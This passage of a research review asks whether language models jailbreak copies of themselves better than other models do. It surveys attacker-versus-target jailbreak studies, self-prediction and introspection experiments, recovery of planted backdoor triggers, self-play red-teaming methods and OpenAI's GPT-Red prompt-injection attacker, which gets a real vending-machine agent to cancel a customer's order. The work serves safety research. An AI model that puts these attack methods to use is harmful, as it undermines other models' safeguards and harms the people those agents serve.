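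Panfilov and colleagues also tested how much the judge used during an attack matters. The judge affected which prompt the attack selected as its best, but not how often at least one of the 25 tries succeeded. TAP did much worse with a weaker judge, but that judge kept ending the search too early. A poor judge within the attack matters less if the attack uses all its tries and a separate judge then scores every answer.

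In self-attacks, a model's skill at judging its own attempts should therefore have little effect on a best-of-25 result. That skill would matter more if the attacker had to choose one prompt to submit.

### Same-model pairs in a large grid

Pairing every attacker with every target gives 638 combinations, which probably include unlocked models attacking the originals they were made from. Panfilov and colleagues analyse trends across all pairs and do not discuss these same-model pairs separately.

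If all 22 originals were among the targets, the grid would contain 22 same-model results, each based on 50 requests, and analyzing them separately could be informative. At a success rate near 69%, a single result has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, too wide to detect a modest same-model advantage. Averaging all 22 would reduce the margin from request sampling to about 3 points. The true margin would be wider, because some attackers work better against certain targets for reasons unrelated to shared weights. The hundreds of cross-model pairs would show how large those differences usually are.

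Testing for a self-attack advantage requires comparing a model's attacks on itself with its attacks on other targets, as well as with the fitted curve. The curve estimates an attacker's strength only from its benchmark score, but some models are better at writing jailbreaks than their scores suggest. Suppose the curve predicts that a model will succeed against itself 69% of the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time, which is 0.6 logits better. If the model also beats the curve by 0.6 logits against other targets, it is a good attacker in general, and the result shows no self-attack advantage.

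The analysis would also need a separate term for models from the same family. Even then, it would measure the advantage of using an unlocked copy, which may differ from the advantage of using an exact copy.

### Attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Kritz and colleagues also compared attackers, using commercial models they had persuaded to write jailbreaks. Their main comparison tested six attackers against two targets, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 200 HarmBench requests. Each attacker first devised its own strategies. If those failed, it worked through eight strategies written by experienced red-teamers, with up to ten cycles for each.

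Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5% of requests, about as well as expert human red-teamers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust than GPT-4o. The best attacker against it, o3, succeeded on 60.5% of requests, which was still worse than the best of the existing attack methods that Kritz and colleagues used as a baseline.

These figures are not comparable with the self-attack rates that Kritz and colleagues tracked across model releases, because the attackers here had human-written strategies and up to 90 cycles instead of ten, and the sets of requests were different. A self-attack rate below 97.5% for GPT-4o, or below 60.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could therefore be due entirely to the smaller search.

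A preliminary experiment gives a better comparison for GPT-4o. Kritz and colleagues ran five attackers against it, including GPT-4o itself, on the same 50 requests. All five used the same human-written strategies and could send six messages per cycle, for up to ten cycles per strategy. An attack counted only if two judges agreed it had worked.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on almost all 50 requests, while Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded on at most 20%. GPT-4o did far worse against itself than Gemini and Sonnet did against it, so sharing the target's weights did not make up for its lack of skill as an attacker.

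The result doesn't rule out that a model has an advantage when attacking itself, because the experiment had only one target. GPT-4o might have done even worse against an equally robust model from another developer. Kritz and colleagues also suspected they had not found the best way to explain the task to GPT-4o.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the six attackers in the main comparison, so it apparently attacked itself under the same rules as the others. o3 was the best attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a success rate of 60.5%, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't have exceeded that rate against itself. Its success rate against GPT-4o was more than 90%.

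That drop does not mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually bad at attacking itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate also fell, from 97.5% against GPT-4o to no more than 60.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a much harder target for another model too. Its tendency to withdraw from attacks may also have lowered its rate against itself.

The results give little sign that similar training makes a model much better at attacking its siblings. OpenAI's o3 was the best attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was also the best against its own sibling, o4-mini, with Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind. The o4-mini result fits a family advantage, but o3's general strength could explain both results.

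Kritz and colleagues ran another same-model attack, this time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had high success rates against it. Most attackers will do well against a target this vulnerable, so there is little room for one to outperform another.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash as attacker, target and judge

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested four reasoning models as attackers against nine targets. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash was both an attacker and a target. The attackers were ordinary commercial or open models, with no further training to remove their safeguards. Each received instructions in its system prompt and held a ten-turn conversation with the target, which could see the conversation so far but not the attacker's reasoning.

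The researchers used 70 harmful requests in seven areas, including cybercrime, weapons and drugs. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 acted as judges and rated each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

At least one conversation reached the top score on 68 of the 70 requests (97.14%), but each request had 36 chances, one for every combination of attacker and target. The attackers still made a large difference, since no target reached the top score on more than 4.3% of the requests when given them directly.

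The totals for each attacker seem to count in the same way, so that a request is a success if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring answer:

| Attacker | Requests with a top score | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87%) | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71%) | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (13%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

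As a target, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave top-scoring answers to 50 of the 70 requests, counting all four attackers, which coincidentally matches its total as an attacker. The other targets ranged from 2 requests for Claude 4 Sonnet to 63 for DeepSeek-V3.

Gemini's success rate against itself was at most 71%, since it can't exceed either total, but it may have been far lower. If Gemini had succeeded against each of the nine targets on only 13% of requests, and these successes were independent of one another, its total would still have been about 71%.

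An estimate of Gemini's self-attack advantage would be imprecise even with the results for every pair, because each pair had only 70 requests. If all the rates were near 50%, where the measurement works best, Gemini's self-attack rate would still need to exceed the expected rate by about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Gemini's role as a judge is another complication, because models sometimes overrate their own answers, but the effect on this measure may be small. Hagendorff and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores, and the average can reach 5 only if all three judges give a 5. If success required an average of 5, a lenient judge could not create a success alone, although a strict one could prevent it. The judges agreed only moderately on exact scores.

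### Persistence and attack skill

Much of the difference in the four attackers' results came from how they behaved during a conversation. Gemini usually stopped asking questions after one success, often thanking the target, so it tended to miss the highest scores. This may be why it provoked the fewest refusals but came third in top-scoring requests. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to stop after a success, sometimes because it recognised what it had done and refused to continue, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

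These habits would affect an attack on any target. If Gemini did worse against itself than Grok 3 Mini did against Gemini, the reason might be that Gemini stopped sooner. Comparing Gemini's results across targets would control for this, provided Gemini stops equally soon against all of them.

Qwen3 235B failed for different reasons. It often revealed its strategy to the target, and it sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Its low rate shows that attackers can differ greatly in ways a general benchmark may miss. The unlocked attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study would be less likely to resist the jailbreak, but unlocking does not train a model to conceal its plans.

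An attacker's measured strength also depends partly on its instructions. DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood its role in Kritz and colleagues' tests but had the highest total of the four attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests, which used different instructions. A model that attacks itself badly with one set of instructions might therefore do well with another.

The Qwen models also allow a comparison within a model family, since Qwen3 235B attacked the smaller Qwen3 30B. Qwen3 235B reached the top score on only 9 requests across all nine targets, so it did so on at most 9 against Qwen3 30B. But Qwen3 30B gave top-scoring answers to 50 requests in total. The three unrelated attackers must have accounted for at least 41 of these, so at least one of them succeeded on 14 or more and did better than Qwen3 235B, despite any benefit Qwen3 235B had from similar training.

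The attackers also seem to have made little use of information about particular targets. They mostly used the persuasion methods suggested in their system prompts, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond that. An attacker that mainly follows general instructions may have information about its own safeguards that it never uses. To find out, researchers would have to ask it to predict its own behaviour and compare its predictions with those of other models.

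## Experiments on what models know about their own behaviour

Several groups have asked models to predict their own behaviour and compared the results with other models' predictions of the same behaviour. Most of the tasks were unrelated to safety. Some groups found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, while other groups found no difference.

### Training models to predict themselves

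Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual design in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a hypothetical prompt and asked it to predict one property of its answer, such as the second character or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options, without writing out any reasoning first. They then ran the model on that prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

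Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour without training for the task. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common answer for that type of question. After training on 30,000 examples of model behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose to 49.4%.

GPT-4o could have improved just by learning general patterns from the examples. To check, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples about the first. If the examples were the only source of information, the two should have done about equally well, but they did not:

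| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The advantage in self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5, a weaker model.

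The self-trained models were also better at estimating how likely they were to give each answer. This would be useful to an attacker, because a model answers some borderline prompts on one run and refuses them on the next.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes these predictions by simulating itself, internally computing the start of its answer and then extracting the property in question. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response.

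If self-prediction works this way, refusals may be relatively easy for a model to predict, since its refusal signal appears before it writes anything. But an attacker also needs a useful answer, and usefulness depends on the whole response.

In the test most similar to a jailbreak, models predicted sycophantic behaviour, such as whether a model would change its answer when a user asked if it was sure. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. So Llama had no advantage in predicting how it would respond to pressure from a user, which an attacker who relies on persuasion needs to know. Self-prediction training also did not clearly improve models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves.

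In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no questions about how the model would now behave. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model's explanations of its answers matched its current behaviour more closely than its original behaviour, as long as at least about 70% of the explanations it was trained on were true of it at that moment.

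These results strengthen the concern that an unlocked attacker would wrongly expect its target to comply, although neither study tested refusals.

### Whether similarity explains the advantage

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data, design and developer. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that these differences make it unfair to compare how well one predicts its own behaviour with how well the other predicts it. A model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so it could make the better predictions without any special access to its own workings. A fairer test would compare it with a nearly identical model.

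They tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, and gave them no extra training. In the first experiment, each model compared two sentences that differed in one respect, only one of them grammatical. The direct measure of a model's preference comes from the probabilities it assigns to the sentences:

Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The second measure, Δmeta, comes from asking the model about the sentences, for example which one is better English, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible replies. If model A can access its own probabilities, its Δmeta should follow its own Δdirect more closely than it follows the Δdirect of a very similar model B.

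Song and colleagues found no such effect. Some of their models differed only in the random seed used in training, and one such model's replies tracked another's probabilities about as well as its own. Across all pairs, replies tracked another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. After accounting for this similarity, the researchers found that a model's replies tracked its own probabilities no better than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in real and nonsense text, gave the same result.

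The twin models are especially relevant to self-jailbreaking because they were trained the same way but have different weights. However, the replies were only weakly related to any model's probabilities. In the grammar experiment, no correlation exceeded 0.25, even between a model's replies and its own probabilities, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage in self-prediction.

Extra training could also explain why Binder and colleagues found an advantage and Song and colleagues did not. But attacker models in jailbreak studies have rarely been trained to predict themselves, so they are more like the models in the language experiments, or like GPT-4o before its self-prediction training.

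Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did train their models, and they included close relatives of the target. They took patterns from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and trained several models to describe in words what kind of text produces each pattern. They scored descriptions of individual features by their agreement with reference descriptions, and descriptions of the model's whole internal state by how well they predicted its activity. Both scores have a maximum of 100:

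| Model giving the description | Individual features | Whole internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after alignment with the target | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target did far better than Qwen and about as well as its two close relatives. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worst until the researchers trained a conversion between its internal activity and the target's. Li and colleagues count this as evidence of privileged access, but most of the benefit evidently comes from having similar internals, which the target's close relatives also have. The models also received the internal patterns as input, which an attacker that can only exchange text with its target would not have.

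Similarity would still be a reason to attack a model with a copy of itself, but an outsider could get much the same benefit from a closely related model.

Some tests have found that models have no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, predict whether their own and each other's answers would be correct. The models were not consistently better at predicting themselves, with or without training for the task. The comparison between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B is especially clean because both have the same number and size of layers, so the training should have worked about equally well on them.

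### Predicting the effect of an edit

An attacker revising a failed prompt has to predict which change will produce a different response. Two studies trained models on a harmless version of this problem and got opposite results.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one of the options. They trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B would change its answer if the hint were removed, and what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same data. Without training, Qwen got both right 8.9% of the time.

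*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used more varied edits. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed what a piece of code would do in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two parameters.

The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and, separately, on questions about each other. Each model answered questions about the other as well as the other model did.

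Both studies compared small Qwen and Llama models, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The length of the response might explain it. Li and colleagues asked about the next token, which a model could plausibly simulate before answering, while Karvonen and colleagues asked about behaviour in full responses. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Llama had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy, where the answers were also short.

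Karvonen and colleagues also tested a much stronger outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the target's behaviour and was given only the conversation and the proposed edit. It did about as well as the models trained to predict themselves, and tools for reading a target's internal activity did not improve its predictions. For edits to ordinary prompts, then, a capable outside model may predict a target's behaviour nearly as well as a model that shares the target's weights.

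In both studies, the model only had to judge an edit that someone else supplied. An attacker also has to think of the edit, and the models Mayne and colleagues tested were bad at that even when there were fewer than 2,000 possible inputs.

The best evidence for self-knowledge in models without special training comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). It measured how much a model's explanations of its answers helped a separate model predict the first model's behaviour. In every family tested, these explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even when the other models were stronger.

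Some of the models could consult their own reasoning when explaining their behaviour, which would give them an advantage over other models. But the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning before answering, also had an advantage. Each model was compared only with explainers from other families, so the advantage could come from shared weights, similar training or both.

A target model's explanation of its own refusal, as in IRIS, might therefore contain information that an outsider's explanation would lack. However, an attacker with different weights could also read the target's explanation.

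### Reporting internal states

Other experiments test whether models can report their current state rather than predict their future behaviour. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, the source of the thermometer example, Song and colleagues asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

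The temperature that models reported depended mostly on the kind of sentence they were asked to write. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence nearly always said that their temperature was high, and those asked for a factual sentence said that it was low, whatever the real setting.

The researchers then compared the self-reports with judgements of the sentence made by the same model in a new conversation and by a different model. Neither the self-reports nor these judgements were better than chance, and the self-reports were no more accurate than other models' judgements.

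*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats this as a sign that apparent introspection may be general reasoning about how such models work. But temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. It takes effect after the network computes the next word's probabilities, so it affects the model's later activity only through the words chosen. A model's tendency to refuse, by contrast, is largely in its weights. Failing to report temperature is therefore weak evidence that models can't report on their refusals.

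Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted internal states in a Claude model to test more directly whether it could notice them. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" or "poetry" produces in the model, then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before the word had appeared in its reply and then named the right concept.

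With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials, but some helpful-only versions often did. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement does not explain its successes.

Lindsey distinguishes introspective reports from other accurate statements a model can make about itself. A model may correctly describe itself as a neural network because it learned this in training. It may also work out that someone has jailbroken it by reading its own strange replies, as any other reader could. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it depends on the model's internal state in a way that does not rely on reading its written output. The model must also represent the state as its own in some way, although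 the experiments give only indirect evidence for this.

Later studies reproduced the detection result in open models but disagree about what it means. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model. The models raised no false alarms in 80 control trials, but they often noticed an injection and named the wrong concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether even detection requires self-knowledge, since a model could react to an irregularity in its processing without representing it as a state of its own. Either way, a model that only notices something unusual has little information to put into a prompt.

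Refusal training may also suppress these reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing refusal directions raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also describes introspection and refusal as in tension in many current models. An unlocked attacker might therefore report its internal states better, but it would no longer have the refusal signal, which is the most important one for it to report.

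An attacker could observe at most its own processing, not the target's, but this could still help. It could read its own draft as if a user had sent it, notice an inclination to refuse, and revise the draft before querying the target. Concept injection does not test this, because Lindsey injected artificial patterns and tuned their strength. An attacker would have to notice a refusal signal that arose naturally, in a context that differs from the target's.

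A model has more information about its own behaviour within a single conversation. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's reply. When asked about the word, the model normally called it an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity. The model apparently used its own earlier states to answer, and a copy in another conversation would not have those states. This may be part of why a target explained failed attacks better than a separate copy did in Kang and colleagues' tests.

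### Predicting refusals

Gondil's test is the closest to self-jailbreaking. It gave Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B 300 requests each, in three wordings. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then answered the same request in a new conversation. None of the requests included a jailbreak.

Gondil measures how well a model separates the requests it will refuse from those it will answer with a statistic called d′:

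d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. For a predictor with no bias toward predicting either outcome, a d′ of 3.5 means being right 96% of the time, and a d′ of 0.5 means 60%. The models scored 2.4 to 3.5 overall, but only 0.5 to 2.1 on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

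Some models were also biased towards predicting refusal. In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal but answered the request. Llama correctly predicted its response to 98.9% of the requests it consistently refused, but only 68.7% of those it consistently answered. An attacker with this bias would send fewer queries but discard many prompts that would have worked.

Confidence ratings could help an attacker choose which drafts to send, but only with some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating for 85% of requests, and 98.3% of those predictions were correct. GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

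The data also allow a rough estimate of how accurately an outsider could predict refusals. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm, and a third of the requests were in the top two. The models refused 0.3% of requests at the middle level and 57% at the next one up. Suppose they also answered nearly everything at the two lowest levels and refused nearly everything at the highest. Someone who predicted a refusal for the top two levels and an answer for the rest would be right about 93% of the time, which matches Sonnet 4's accuracy of 93.0%.

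High accuracy on this mix of requests therefore doesn't require self-knowledge. Jailbreaks would be a better test because they are designed to make the target answer requests it would normally refuse, so judging how harmful a request is would not be enough to predict the outcome. Researchers could give the target and several other models the same successful and failed jailbreaks and ask each model to predict which had worked. Even if the target were clearly more accurate than the others, this would show only that it can choose well among finished prompts.

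### Naming a hidden trigger

Experiments on hidden triggers come closer to construction, because the model has to produce the text that causes the behaviour. The best-known example is Betley and colleagues' *Tell me about yourself* (2025), which trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then describe the behaviour. In their paper on language, Song and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that the models' earlier training data may already have linked insecure code with descriptions of it.

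Models were worse at naming a trigger than at describing a behaviour. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley and colleagues showed a model an example of the bad behaviour, asked for a prompt that could have caused it, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. Models failed this test after ordinary training, but larger ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, succeeded after further training on reversed examples, in which the response came before the prompt.

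This runs in the same direction as writing a jailbreak, from a desired response back to a prompt. But the reversed examples contained the trigger, so the model had already been trained to write the text it later had to produce. A model used to attack itself has had no such training, since developers have no reason to train it to write jailbreaks that still work against it.

Shen and colleagues first tried similar training on reversed examples, which barely helped. They then also rewarded a model for guesses that worked on a frozen copy. Details of the training suggest that the model found its trigger mostly by searching. At first, good guesses were so rare that it learned almost nothing, and the researchers had to store the best ones and reuse them in later rounds. For four of the five triggers, success then rose abruptly, in one case within about 20 training steps.

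The exception was a coding model that had learned to write insecure code when it saw its trigger. Its success rose gradually because it kept finding ordinary, unplanted phrases that had the same effect. These phrases are more like jailbreaks than the planted triggers, since many different ones worked and partial success could guide the search.

Some of the planted triggers may have been easy to guess. The trigger that switched off a model's refusals was a common computing term for running a command with special permissions, so a model with no access to the target's weights might well try it early.

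## Training against copies and training separate attackers

In the trigger experiments, a model learned to attack a frozen copy of itself. Self-play also trains the copy. An attacker writes prompts, a defender answers them, and both improve through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. When the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another.

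One network can play both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. Every update changes both, so the attacker always faces an exact copy of itself. Alternatively, developers can start two networks from the same weights and train each in its own role, in which case they stop being copies after the first update.

*Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (2024) describes a forerunner called ADV-LLM, which repeatedly tuned an attacker model on its own successful attacks but did not train the target model.

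### One set of weights in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The paper first appeared in June 2025.

Each game starts from a request, which may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites it, and the defender answers the rewritten version. Both reason in text that the other role can't see. A judge model then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmfulness of its reply and another for refusing or answering appropriately. If both amounts are 1, the rewards are:

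| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, since it could otherwise win points by changing the request.

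Training one model to both attack and defend pushes its weights in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each attack's reward only with the rewards of other attacks, and likewise for defences. They found this separation critical for a single model to learn both roles.

They also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, no prompt gets an unsafe reply. They assume that an unsafe reply earns the defender −1 and a refusal earns it at least 0. If some prompt still got an unsafe reply, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

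The proof doesn't require the two roles to share weights. It also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge rates the reply as safe.

Self-RedTeam made models safer, but many attacks still worked. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 86.4% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The plain requests used in training came from the same collection, which may have helped the models on this test. PAIR, which was not used in training, succeeded on 10.8% of requests against Qwen2.5-14B, down from 21.8%.

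To test whether the changing opponent mattered, they also trained Qwen2.5-14B as a defender against a fixed set of attacks. Some versions received additional training on ordinary conversations. Chat quality here is the model's win rate against a GPT-4 model:

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
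| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

Self-play gave better protection than fixed attacks in both cases. The conversations restored the model's chat quality but undid some of the safety gains from self-play.

An attacker also benefits from a changing opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

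These comparisons show the value of an opponent that adapts. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model in both roles, argues that a fixed outside attacker cannot keep producing the new strategies a defender needs to face. This is a good argument against fixed attackers, but it doesn't apply to separate attackers that keep learning.

### Two networks that learn separately

Some researchers train one model as both attacker and defender, while others use separate models to avoid conflicts in training (*ACEA*, 2026). *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two roles' opposing goals produce conflicting updates when they share the same weights. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the attacker may also learn to refuse to write attacks, since the same weights are being trained to refuse harmful requests.

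Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. "Necessarily" seems too strong, because a model could write a jailbreak and still refuse the request inside it. But the developer would be releasing a model trained to write attacks, and users might find a way to get it to write them.

AdvGame uses two networks, an attacker and a defender. For Qwen2.5-7B, both start from the same model and then diverge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker starts from an unlocked version because the ordinary one refused to write attacks.

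AdvGame's rewards also differ from Self-RedTeam's. Paulus and colleagues worried that an attacker whose reward was the opposite of the defender's could win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused.

They compared several versions of Qwen2.5-7B on fixed collections of attacks, including DAN, a set of well-known jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona:

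| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, replies scored individually | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, full method with an attacker that doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |

The version of AdvGame that scores replies individually is the closest match to Self-RedTeam. It was safer on all three collections, but that could be due to its different rewards rather than its separate weights.

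Much of the full method's advantage comes from other changes. Its judge compares pairs of replies, and the models that generate the training text use a running average of recent weights. Having the judge score replies individually raised the WildJailbreak rate from 8.5% to 30.8%, and dropping the running average raised it to 49.5%.

Wen and colleagues' system, MAGIC, also beat Self-RedTeam, but by less. TAP succeeded on 35.6% of requests against Qwen2.5-7B trained with MAGIC and 40.0% against the version trained with Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues measured almost the same TAP rate for Self-RedTeam, 40.3%, but only 10.0% for AdvGame. Both MAGIC and AdvGame use separate networks, so other parts of the training must matter a great deal. Wen and colleagues also gave MAGIC's attacker a head start by first training it on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, with reasoning written by Gemini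 2.5 Pro.

These two studies show less clearly than Liu and colleagues' results whether the attacker needs to keep learning. In AdvGame, training against an attacker that kept improving roughly halved the rate of successful attacks on WildJailbreak but barely changed it on HarmBench. In MAGIC, a defender trained against a frozen attacker was harder to break on WildJailbreak, where 12.7% of attacks succeeded compared with 19.8% when the attacker kept learning. But it also answered fewer harmless requests in one test, 81% instead of 95%.

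None of the comparisons here tests the effect of sharing weights alone. A clean test would train one model as both attacker and defender, and two initially identical networks with one in each role, using the same rewards, judge and learning method. Researchers could then run both attackers against both defenders, which would also show whether an attacker does unusually well against a defender that shares its weights.

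### GPT-Red

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, an attacker that mainly writes prompt injections. According to Wallace and colleagues, the training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red started with the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5, so it began as a copy of one of its opponents.

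In each round, a defender works on a task such as searching the web, handling email or editing code. GPT-Red may change one limited part of what the defender reads, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The training discards these trial runs and rewards GPT-Red only if the final attack follows the rules and succeeds. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the planted instructions and finishing its original task.

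Testing and revising attacks helps even without special training. In a preliminary experiment, Wallace and colleagues let a helpful-only model query a GPT-5 model a fixed number of times. The helpful-only model succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

Wallace and colleagues then compared GPT-Red with people and with GPT-5.5 on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The researchers caution that this does not show GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would not.

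The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more informative about self-attack because GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 began with identical weights. Both therefore started with the same information about their own model family, and GPT-Red's advantage came from training. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

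GPT-Red also succeeded against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, although it had only partial information about how the agent worked. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to change a price, place an order and cancel another customer's order. These attacks did not require GPT-Red to be a copy of the model behind the agent.

#### One defender or many

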